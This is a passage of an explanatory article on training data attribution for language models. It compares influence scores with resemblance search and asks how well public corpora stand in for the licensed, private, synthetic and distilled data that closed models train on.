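# Crediting public text for what unseen training data did: licensed, private and generated data in the attribution of language model behavior

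## How a model's output is traced to training text

Training data attribution is the attempt to identify which training examples are responsible for something a language model does, such as stating a particular date or habitually flattering the user. In *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey of the field, Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) define the task as measuring how changing part of the training data would change the probability of a given output. People want to use these measurements to find faulty data, check where a claim came from, and pay the writers whose work a model relies on.

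Nearly all attribution methods require access to the training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models. Researchers who study a closed model therefore often search a public collection of text instead, and credit whatever they find there for the model's output. How accurate that attribution is depends on what the model was trained on, which differs considerably between stages of training.

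### What each stage of training uses

Few developers publish the data for every stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its model families from start to finish.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Olmo 3's pretraining mix holds 5.9 trillion tokens. About 76% come from web pages in Common Crawl, an archive of the public web, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code on GitHub. The rest come from preprints, encyclopedias and pages about mathematics.

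The next stage is mid-training, a shorter run on text that the developer picks to strengthen particular skills. Olmo 3 uses 100 billion tokens for this stage, aimed mostly at mathematics, code and question answering. About 58% of them are synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote or rewrote. This synthetic data includes step-by-step reasoning from other developers' models, including Google's Gemini. A further run on 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, teaches the model to handle long documents.

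Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually has three parts:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts together with the answers it should give.
- Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better and one as worse, and makes the better kind more likely.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a checker or another model scores them, and training raises the probability of whatever scored well. The score is the reward signal.

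In reinforcement learning the developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring, and the text that the model learns from is its own.

### The ideal test

Suppose a training procedure A turns a dataset S into a model A(S), and b is some measure of behavior, such as the probability that the model gives a certain answer. The removal effect of a training example z is then

b(A(S)) − b(A(S without z)).

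An example's influence on a behavior is how much the behavior changes when the model is retrained from the beginning without that example. The definition also applies to a set of examples, which matters because a fact often appears in many places, and removing one copy of fifty may change nothing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, state the idea as a prediction that a model trained without the responsible examples will no longer show the behavior.

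Nobody can run this test on a large model one document at a time. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Its pretraining mix contains 3.87 billion documents, and each would need its own training run.

The test is practical on small datasets. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, plants false facts in a training set, for example by swapping Italy for Canada, and uses each method to rank the training examples by how responsible they are. It then deletes the ten top-ranked examples for each entity, retrains the model, and counts how often the model still repeats the falsehood. The model did so less often when attribution methods chose the deletions than when simpler baselines did. At full scale, researchers use one of two substitutes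 for the test.

### Search by resemblance, and influence scores

One substitute is to look for training text that resembles the output. The strictest version looks for the same words in the same order. A looser one ranks documents by the keywords they share with the output. The standard formula for this, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and corrects for document length. An even looser version uses embeddings. A separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and the search returns the texts whose lists are closest to the output's. A variant compares the internal states of the model under study instead of embeddings from a separate model. All of these methods assume that an example close to the output in some space of features probably influenced it, as Schoenegger and Roth (2026) explain in *On Representational and Functional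 Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*.

Influence scores try to estimate the removal effect itself. They use gradients. For any piece of text, the gradient lists how the model's prediction error on that text would change if one nudged each of its parameters. If the gradient for a training document d points the same way as the gradient for an output q, then a training step on d also makes q more likely. The usual formula is

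score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d),

where L is the prediction error, ∇L is its gradient, and H (the Hessian) corrects for the fact that the error is more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, the formula estimates what happens when one example gets very slightly more weight in training. Going from there to full removal is an extrapolation, and it can fail: *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

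Yu and colleagues compared the two substitutes on a test with a known answer. They taught a small model fictitious facts, for example that an invented function always returns a certain value, so that only the documents they had written could be the source. With one document per fact, a gradient method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the true sources. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, it recovered under 10%. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout. The test somewhat favored keyword search, because the invented function names appeared in both the question and the source documents, and few real questions share such a distinctive term with their sources. Much of the gradient methods' trouble was also fixable. Yu and colleagues found that the useful signal was in a handful of tokens, and that the standard methods lose it by averaging over the whole document. Counting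 only the highest-scoring tokens and changing the error function used to compute the gradients raised the share of sources recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points.

The choice of method matters because different methods give different results. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods from the same family ranked the training data in moderately similar ways, but agreement between families was low and varied with the task. A claim that a document "influenced" an output therefore means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

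### Tracing with the whole training set in hand

OLMoTrace, a public tool from Ai2, shows what resemblance search can do under the best conditions. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it to match a model's response against all of that model's training data within seconds. For OLMo 2 32B, an earlier Ai2 model, that data consists of the following:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens | Share of tokens |
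|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion | 99.2% |
| Mid-training (sources not already in pretraining) | 81 million | 34 billion | 0.7% |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion | 0.03% |
| Total | 3,164 million | 4,611 billion | 100% |

OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data. It uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. For each position in the response, the tool looks up where the rest of the response would fall in that list, and the longest match is found in the entries next to that place. This takes only one lookup per position, which avoids scanning trillions of tokens for every possible stretch. The tool then drops any match that sits inside a longer one, runs past the end of a sentence, or breaks off in the middle of a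 word.

Most of the remaining matches are uninteresting because they are common phrases. To keep the rare ones, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and retains the matches with the lowest products, one for every twenty tokens of response. Responses in Liu and colleagues' tests averaged 458 tokens, which leaves 23 matches. The tool then fetches up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping matches into a single highlight, and ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the response together as the query. The search took about 4.5 seconds on average.

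The results are useful but imprecise. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the top-ranked document for each of 98 conversations, and it judged 63% of these documents relevant. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), which presents a later tool built on the same steps, points out that a merged highlight may never occur as a whole anywhere in the data. Exact matching can also fail when the text is slightly altered. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, in tests with program code, renaming the variables broke the long matches into short, common fragments, after which the true source no longer ranked first.

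Liu and colleagues warn users of their tool not to read a retrieved document as the cause of an output, or even as evidence for it. Hanna Hajishirzi, who directs language research at Ai2, told GeekWire that "scientifically, we won't say this is the cause", though she finds the link intuitive when the words appear in the training data. Her position is reasonable, because a match shows that the model could have been trained on the phrase, but not whether the output would have been different without it.

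In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo solved a competition problem in combinatorics, and the tool found one line of the calculation word for word in the post-training data. That data has 1.6 billion tokens, a tiny part of the total, but a search of the pretraining text alone would have missed this match.

### When the data are closed

Most outsiders are in a worse position than that. OpenAI described GPT-4's data only as a mix of "licensed, created, and publicly-available" sources, according to a table of disclosures in *Chasing Shadows* (2025). Downloadable models are not much better documented. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited 27 releases that came with weights but only limited access to the data and code behind them. None gave an adequate breakdown of its pretraining data by subject area.

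Researchers have two workarounds and often need both. A proxy corpus is a public text collection that they search in place of the real training data. A surrogate model is an open model that they study in place of the closed one. Resemblance search requires only the output and some text to search, so a proxy corpus is enough. Influence scores require gradients, which can't be computed without the model's parameters, so researchers studying a closed model also need a surrogate.

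Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested surrogates trained on the same data as the target. Surrogates with the same type of architecture as the target gave attribution scores close to the target's, even when their size differed, but those with a different architecture did not. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the outsider has the full training set, because they think the task is not well defined when data is missing. For example, a document that the developer never used has a removal effect of zero, but it can still rank first in a search of the proxy corpus.

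Surrogates raise a related worry. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted sentences from prompts and recorded how the answers of open and closed models shifted. For a typical open–closed pair, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for 67% of the variation in the other's, but the effect of deleting a sentence on one model accounted for only 40% of the variation in the effect on the other. Although the experiment concerned prompts rather than training data, it shows that two models can give the same answer for different reasons.

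The collections that serve as proxies overlap heavily, since nearly all of them draw on Common Crawl. C4 is a cleaned English extract of it. FineWeb takes 15 trillion tokens from 96 of its snapshots and, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) acknowledges, contains only web pages. The Pile is more varied, with 22 sources that include academic papers, books, code and conversations, according to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Dolma, Ai2's older collection, also mixes sources, but *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that version 1.6 was 75% Common Crawl pages, 13% code and 0.2% books. The Common Pile restricts itself to public-domain and openly licensed text. Several collections are searchable online through infini-gram, the search engine that OLMoTrace uses. Its *API Endpoint* page lists DCLM-baseline, another filtered web collection, at 4.3 trillion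 tokens, Dolma 1.7 at 2.6 trillion and RedPajama, a mix of web pages and other sources, at 1.4 trillion.

Researchers sometimes use a convenient substitute for a model's training data even when the real data are public. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traced OLMo 2 models through an existing index of Dolma 1.7, because building a new index would have been too much work. Ai2 had trained those models on a newer and larger mix.

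The gap is wider with a closed model, and five kinds of missing data account for much of it. Licensed books and news are texts that a developer pays a publisher to use. Private code comes from repositories that their owners never made public. Human preference data record which of two answers a person judged better. Synthetic data are texts that a model wrote or rewrote for training, often to a developer's specification. Developers also use the outputs of other models for distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher).

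## What closed models train on that public corpora lack

The five kinds of missing data differ greatly in size. Some recent models were trained on several trillion tokens of synthetic text, more than all the web text in many open corpora, while a complete set of post-training data can be as small as a couple of billion tokens. Almost all the exact figures come from developers who publish their methods. The evidence for closed models is less complete and comes from press reports of contracts, one unusually informative lawsuit, and accusations by competitors and governments.

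### Licensed and purchased books and news

A developer can license professionally written text, buy copies of it, or take it without permission. Everything-PR (2026), a trade site that tracks the licences, counted more than 40 deals with publishers by late November 2026. The largest, which News Corp and OpenAI signed in May 2024, is reportedly worth $250 million or more over five years. Meta reportedly pays News Corp up to $50 million a year, and Google pays the forum site Reddit about $60 million. Both parties have confirmed the terms in only a minority of these deals.

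The price of a licensing deal is a poor guide to how much text it includes, because the contracts often cover more than training. Amazon pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*, and the payment also covers the right to deliver article summaries through Alexa. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) confirms that the agreement includes training Amazon's language models. Such a licence shows only that a developer may use the text. It is still unknown how much of the text went into a particular model, and at which stage.

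The record on books is better because of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit that three authors brought against the developer of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup wrote in the *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that Anthropic downloaded millions of copyrighted books from pirate sites. It also bought printed books, tore off the bindings and scanned every page. The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, summarizes the order's totals as over seven million pirated books and millions of purchased ones. Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not.

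At roughly 100,000 tokens per book, Anthropic's library of seven million books would come to 700 billion tokens, or about 12% of the size of Olmo 3's whole pretraining mix. This is an estimate of the library's size, not the training set's. Many of the files were probably duplicates, and the court considered the copies that Anthropic used to train specific models separately from those it stored.

We may never know exactly what some OpenAI models trained on. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reports that OpenAI destroyed at least two datasets of books that it had trained on. Unless copies survive, no court order or disclosure rule can make the datasets searchable.

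Books usually enter during pretraining. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, lists them alongside web pages, code and synthetic text. Books also help in the later stage that teaches a model to handle long documents. Ettinger and colleagues mention a published recipe for that stage, ProLong, which uses 20 billion tokens from books and code.

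### Private code

Private code can come from a developer's own repositories, companies that license their code, users of a coding assistant whose terms allow it, or contractors hired to write new programs.

The form of the data depends on how the developer obtains it. A repository is a directory of files, often with years of revisions, review comments and tests, and it suits pretraining and mid-training. A contractor may instead write a reinforcement learning task for post-training. The task consists of a repository containing a fault, an instruction to fix it, and tests that pass only when the fix works.

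OpenAI's description of GPT-4's data as "licensed, created, and publicly-available" could cover all of this but gives no amounts. Figures for code as a whole exist for more open models. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), for example, source code in 43 programming languages makes up 15% of the pretraining blend. The A.X K2 team substantially increased its share of repository-level code and of records of AI agents using tools. Neither disclosure separates private code from public code, so neither helps much here.

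*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives one indirect hint about the number of tasks. It describes competitors who use Anthropic's models to produce the "tens of thousands of unique tasks" that reinforcement learning needs. If closed developers work at a similar scale, their tasks contain very little text compared with any code corpus, though the model's attempts at them could contain far more.

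The public substitute for private code is code from GitHub, which resembles it more in format than in content. Olmo 3's main code source is Stack-Edu, a corpus of 137 billion tokens filtered for educational programming material. Ettinger and colleagues repeated those tokens about three times on average to reach 409 billion in the final mix. A corpus selected for teaching value will have plenty of clean, self-contained examples but less of what fills a company's private repositories, such as old internal libraries and half-finished migrations.

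### Human preference data

Preference data come from people whom a developer or data vendor pays to compare answers, and from users who click on the answer they prefer. Each item contains a pair of answers and a mark for the better one, and may also include ratings or a written reason. Developers use these comparisons directly in preference tuning, or to train a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

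NVIDIA published its human-annotated preference set with Nemotron-4 340B, along with the reward model and the prompts it used to generate synthetic data. Outsiders can therefore inspect every step from human judgment to reward signal for one model family. OpenAI's word "created" might cover human comparisons for GPT-4, but an outsider can't tell how many there were, who made them or what instructions they followed.

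Those instructions are the main reason a public set is a weak substitute. If one company tells its graders to favor brief answers and another tells them to favor thorough ones, the same pair of answers gets opposite labels. Two preference sets can therefore have the same format, and even the same prompts, but train opposite habits.

The judgments used in training now come from models as well as people. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against a rubric, in effect using it as the reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. If the accusation is right, DeepSeek's models learned partly from the judgments of Claude, which had itself learned from judgments that Anthropic collected.

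### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is the best quantified of the five kinds, and the amounts are large. Developers mainly produce it by having a model either rewrite an existing document or write something new from a topic or an example. A rewrite can turn a rambling web page into a clear explanation or a list of questions and answers.

Ettinger and colleagues used the second method for TinyMATH, a small part of Olmo 3's mid-training data. They generated 100 similar problems for each of 7,500 problems in an existing training set, then generated Python solutions and plain-English conversations about those solutions. For the long-document stage, they inserted model-written exercises into scientific PDFs. Some exercises involve counting how many times a word occurs, and others recast the material as a game show, a debate or a dinner party. PDFs with these exercises supply about 16% of the tokens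 in that stage.

Rewriting produces much more text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA applied five rewriting prompts to pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots and got 2.1 trillion new tokens, over a third the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. NVIDIA did the rewriting with Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Several other developers report both the amount of synthetic data and the total, so readers can calculate the synthetic share. *KORMo* (2025) and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describe Korean models. *K2-V2* (2025) covers an open model from the Institute of Foundation Models, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) covers one for which an outside firm, DatologyAI, prepared all the pretraining data.

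| Source | Pretraining tokens | Synthetic part | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues (Olmo 3) | 5.9 trillion | None listed | 0% |
| *K2-V2* | 12 trillion | 950 billion words | 10% |
| *Solar Open Technical Report* | 19.7 trillion | 4.5 trillion tokens | 23% |
| *KORMo* | 3.5 trillion | At least 1 trillion tokens | At least 29% |
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | 17 trillion, sampled from a mix of 20 trillion | Over 8 trillion tokens generated | 40% |

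The shares for K2-V2 and Trinity Large are estimates. The first assumes 1.3 tokens per word, and the second assumes that all the generated text went into the mix.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), on the successors to K2-V2, gives the highest absolute figure for synthetic data, about 10 trillion tokens. Nearly 17% of the corpus consists of worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The developers left most of this text unchecked. They did not compare the math solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. They argue that a solution with a mistake still contains many useful tokens, and that strict checking would make the data less varied. An odd error in such a model's output may therefore come from synthetic text and have no public source.

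The overall share of synthetic text can mislead, because developers concentrate it late in training. In Solar Open it reaches 64% in the later phases. Olmo 3 has none listed in pretraining and about 58% in mid-training. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 23.5 on Ai2's collection of math tests after pretraining and 59.8 after mid-training, which added only 100 billion tokens to the previous 5.9 trillion. The mid-training mix also includes ordinary web pages and code, so the gain can't all be credited to synthetic text. But in a separate trial on equal parts of TinyMATH and web text, the score on one math benchmark rose by 13.2 points. Searching only the pretraining mix would therefore miss the source of much of Olmo 3's mathematical ability.

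All of these numbers come from developers who release their models' weights. Closed developers have the same incentives to use synthetic data and stronger models to generate it, so they probably don't use much less of it. This is an inference, and their actual shares could be well above or below those in the table.

### Outputs of other models

Distillation overlaps with synthetic data, as NVIDIA's use of Qwen3 shows. In practice, they differ in what the developer wants from the other model. When a model rewrites a web page, the content comes mostly from the page, whereas in distillation the developer wants the student to learn the teacher's own way of reasoning, coding or answering. A distillation example is usually a prompt with the teacher's answer, preferably including the reasoning that led to it. Developers mostly use these examples in mid-training and post-training.

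Anthropic notes that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. When a closed developer does this, the smaller model's training data may include a large body of text that no outsider has seen, generated by a larger model that may itself be unreleased.

A model's licence sometimes shows which other models wrote some of its training data. *EngGPT2* (2026) used a set of model-written examples that NVIDIA published for supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote the examples, so the terms also place any publicly released model trained on them under the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. A developer who follows the terms therefore has to leave a record that the model was trained on Qwen and DeepSeek output.

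Unauthorized distillation leaves much weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. For comparison, the whole post-training set of OLMo 2 32B has 1.7 million documents. Most of the exchanges concerned coding and tool use. DeepSeek also prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which yields training data for step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic identified the companies through IP addresses and request metadata, which outsiders can't examine, and its figures count exchanges rather than training examples.

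On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies accuse the companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They allege that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model and GPT-4o for Kimi K2, and that Z.AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning.

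Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. Billions of tokens would be a negligible share of pretraining data, but they could be central to post-training, since OLMo 2's post-training data totaled only 1.6 billion tokens. The accusation is therefore most plausible if it refers to post-training, and the agencies do name supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as Moonshot's purposes.

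The agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of its V3 and R1 models, and they list Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 among the US models it targeted. But DeepSeek first released V3 and R1 around the turn of 2025, before either of those US models existed, so their outputs could only have gone into later versions of V3 and R1.

Chinese officials rejected the advisory. A foreign ministry spokesperson called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the outlet's request for comment. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*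 (2026). That description of distillation is hard to dispute. In July, Nvidia's chief executive had published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate development methods with unauthorized data collection, according to a Caixin Global (2026) summary that the outlet labels as AI-generated.

A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, had made a more concrete objection that same month, when US officials first accused the company over Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes him pointing out that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against any large role for Fable in K3's pretraining. It is weaker against a role in post-training, which took about nine days for Olmo 3's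 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, although K3 would presumably need longer. It also doesn't apply to the older Claude and GPT models that the agencies list. OpenAI also accused Moonshot on September 30, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Anyone who wants to trace the behavior of one of these models faces a dispute over how the developers got the data and how much they took. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation matters across China's AI sector. They also do not measure its effect on any single model.

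### What public corpora contain anyway

Some of the data that closed models train on is also in public corpora, and books are the clearest example. Anthropic's pirated books came from collections such as Books3 and Library Genesis, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Books3 was also one of the sources of The Pile, so researchers who search an old copy of The Pile are searching some of the same books. Alsup noted that some of the books Anthropic bought overlapped with those it had pirated. There is a fair chance that a copy of a well-known book has circulated somewhere. Researchers also have tests for whether a model has seen a book that was never public.

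Newer open corpora are more careful about what they include, which makes them worse stand-ins for closed models' training data in this respect. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has no category for books, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04% of it. Ai2's crawler for academic PDFs follows each site's rules for crawlers and does not bypass paywalls, so a subscription journal's article is in the corpus only if someone also posted it for free.

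Public corpora contain some of the news that publishers license. Common Crawl stores whatever a site sends to its crawler, which can be the full text of a paywalled article, and other sites copy articles without permission. But a licence also gives access to archives and to pages that publishers block crawlers from reading. The public text of a newspaper is therefore likely to be an uneven sample of the licensed text, with many copies of popular stories and much of the archive missing.

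Text written by other models has reached public corpora in large but unknown amounts. Olmo 3's web pages come from 104 Common Crawl snapshots up to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the pages for spam, length, repetition, language and quality, but none of those steps checks whether a person wrote the page. When they found several near-copies of a page, they kept the most recent. The choice of proxy corpus makes a big difference because C4, which dates from April 2019, cannot contain any ChatGPT output, while a corpus from 2024 may contain a good deal.

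Model-written text also influenced which web pages Ai2 kept for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues scored pages for quality with a classifier trained to tell good examples from ordinary web text. The good examples included OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, which consist largely of answers by OpenAI's models, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, as well as human answers from a Reddit forum. The team repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times in the training mix. The public text in Olmo 3 therefore leans toward pages that resemble a chatbot's answers, including pages that people wrote. A search for the source of an assistant's style will find many matches in a corpus selected this way.

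Some synthetic and post-training data are public. NVIDIA's rewritten version of Common Crawl has 1.9 trillion tokens, and KORMo's developers reused a trillion of them. OLMo 2's open mid-training mix includes math text generated by GPT-4o, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) documents, and Olmo 3's includes 246 million tokens of reasoning generated by Gemini. If a model was trained on these sets, a researcher using a proxy corpus that omits them, such as a plain web corpus, can search the published sets as well. Developers of closed models may use some of the same sets, but they probably rely more on text that their own models generate from unpublished prompts.

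Ai2's work on math data suggests how closely a public imitation can match the original dataset. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use SwallowMath, a published set of math web pages rewritten by a Llama model, but its licence was too restrictive. They made CraneMath instead by applying the same prompt to the same pages with Qwen3. In short training trials, SwallowMath raised scores on two math benchmarks by 16.0 and 24.5 points, and CraneMath, which is somewhat larger, raised them by 18.5 and 27.4. Models learned about the same skills from the two sets, even though the sentences were different. A researcher who had only CraneMath could learn a lot about why a model trained on SwallowMath got better at math, but could easily find no matches when searching it for the exact words of that model's answers.

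## The case that public text is a good enough stand-in

CraneMath showed that different sentences can teach the same skills, and defenders of proxy corpora extend that lesson to training data in general. They argue that large models all learn from the same web, so a public crawl contains the same kinds of material even when the individual documents differ. Post-training uses far less text, and on this view it mostly selects among skills and traits that the model already has. Many claims about behavior also concern only a kind of text, such as stories about dangerous robots, and a researcher can study those without knowing which stories the developer used. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) defend their own proxy on the grounds that both it and the undisclosed data draw heavily on web crawls, and that they claim to identify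 only the kind of content involved.

### How much of a model's text is in public corpora

The best measurement of coverage comes from *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), which searched four public corpora for text that ChatGPT had produced. The corpora were The Pile (0.4 TB), RefinedWeb (1.1 TB), RedPajama (2.2 TB) and Dolma (5.6 TB), which came to about 9 TB after the team removed duplicate documents. A match had to be at least 50 tokens long. In news articles newer than the corpora, the team had found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and they doubled that length to be safe.

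They then searched Google by hand for 494 passages. Of these, 70 were in the corpora and 150 were on the web, so the corpora held fewer than half of the passages that a web search could find. Some of that gap may arise because they accepted near-verbatim matches in the hand check. The other 344 passages could be the model's own composition or text that was never on the public web, and they couldn't tell which with this method.

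A second result is more favorable to public corpora because it shows that the returns from adding text fall quickly. Searching a random 200 GB subset, about 2% of the collection, would have found nearly 20% of the matches. A curve fitted to a quarter of the data predicted the full result almost exactly. Nasr and colleagues extended the curve to project that doubling the corpora would find about 20% more matches, and concluded that their collection was large enough for nearly tight estimates.

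They flag as critical the assumption that any added text would resemble the text they already had. Licensed or generated data would violate it. Suppose that a fifth of the passages ChatGPT memorized came from a newspaper archive with no copies on the open web. No subset of the public corpora would contain any of them, whatever its size, so the curve would look the same and still project a 20% gain. The curve would also miss synthetic text that a developer never released. It shows that the public corpora were running out of new public matches, but doesn't measure how much of the training data they covered.

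Even for public text, the assumption looks doubtful. If matches grow by 20% each time the corpus doubles, getting from 70 passages to 150 would take just over four doublings, or roughly 160 TB of similar text, yet an ordinary web search found that many. Of the four corpora, RefinedWeb, which is mostly generic Common Crawl pages, had the fewest matches despite being more than twice the size of The Pile. Almost all of RedPajama's matches were also in one of the other corpora. Nasr and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's training data was more like Dolma or The Pile. A researcher choosing a proxy should therefore consider the mix of sources at least as much as the size.

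The matched passages seem to come from pretraining, since a sibling model that was probably fine-tuned on different data had memorized the same ones. The measurement therefore provides little evidence of how well public corpora cover post-training data.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) later studied ordinary use in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave 3,696 everyday writing prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, then searched a similar 10 TB collection for any stretch of at least 50 characters from the answers. Matches covered about 7% of the text from Gemini models and over 15% of the text from Claude 3 Opus. The average for encyclopedia-style prompts was above 27%.

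Fifty characters is only about ten words, so some matches must be coincidences. But the median text that people wrote for comparable tasks had no match, and overlap was almost twice as high in news articles about events before a model's training cutoff as in articles about later events. These comparisons are good evidence that models from four competing developers have memorized a lot of the same public text. Aerni and colleagues treat their percentages as a lower bound, because the collection ends in March 2022 and has no private sources.

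### Predicting closed models from public word counts

Another way to test a proxy is to see whether it predicts what a closed model gets right. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was much better at counting the items in a list when the right answer was a common number, such as 100, than when it was a rarer one, such as 83. The frequencies came from the first billion words of C4. Large numbers are both rarer and harder to count to, so the comparison with size is important:

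| What GPT-4 counted | Correlation of accuracy with the number's frequency in C4 | Correlation with the number's size |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Characters | 0.88 | 0.76 |

*GuessBench* (2025) found a similar pattern when GPT-4o guessed what players had built in the video game Minecraft. The model's accuracy correlated with how often the concept appeared in Dolma 1.7, at 0.85 or 0.77 depending on how the concepts were grouped. These correlations are between group averages, which tend to correlate more strongly than single items, so they overstate how well frequency could predict a particular answer.

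Frequency also predicts which books a model knows. In *Speak, Memory* (2023), GPT-4 had to fill in missing character names in passages from novels. It did better on books whose passages had more search results in Google, Bing, C4 and The Pile. The correlation was weaker for books in copyright, partly because fewer copies are online. Those are also the books a developer is most likely to have licensed, bought or pirated.

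The pattern is weaker in later models but still present. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the *Embers* tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. When o1 decoded messages in a simple letter-shifting cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical order instead of alphabetical order. The gap came back when the team made the sorting harder by using only words that start with "i".

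Other studies find that the effect depends on the model. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested how well models recall the ID codes of concepts in formal catalogs. Accuracy rose with how often the code and the concept's name appeared together on the web. Weaker models' wrong answers leaned toward frequent concepts, but GPT-4's did not. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of a model's statements about an entity that were correct. For DeepSeek V3.2, that share rose from 37% for obscure entities to 48% for popular ones, while Llama 4 Scout showed no such trend.

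Wikipedia page views can work fairly well as a stand-in for training data, even though they aren't a text corpus. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probability that 22 models assigned to the names of people, places and things. The correlation was positive for every model and averaged 0.70. The actual training data still does better where it is available. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions in the training data of OLMo models, and the models' judgments of popularity followed those counts more closely than they followed Wikipedia popularity.

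I would trust a public corpus to show how common something is. The number 100 is more common than 83 in almost any large body of English, whether or not someone had to pay for the text. But correlations between these frequencies and a model's behavior can't show where the model learned something.

### Post-training as selection

Even a perfect copy of the pretraining data would be of limited use if a model's behavior came mainly from post-training. The usual reply is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in 2023. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with users. The original evidence was that training a pretrained model on 1,000 examples was enough to make it follow instructions well.

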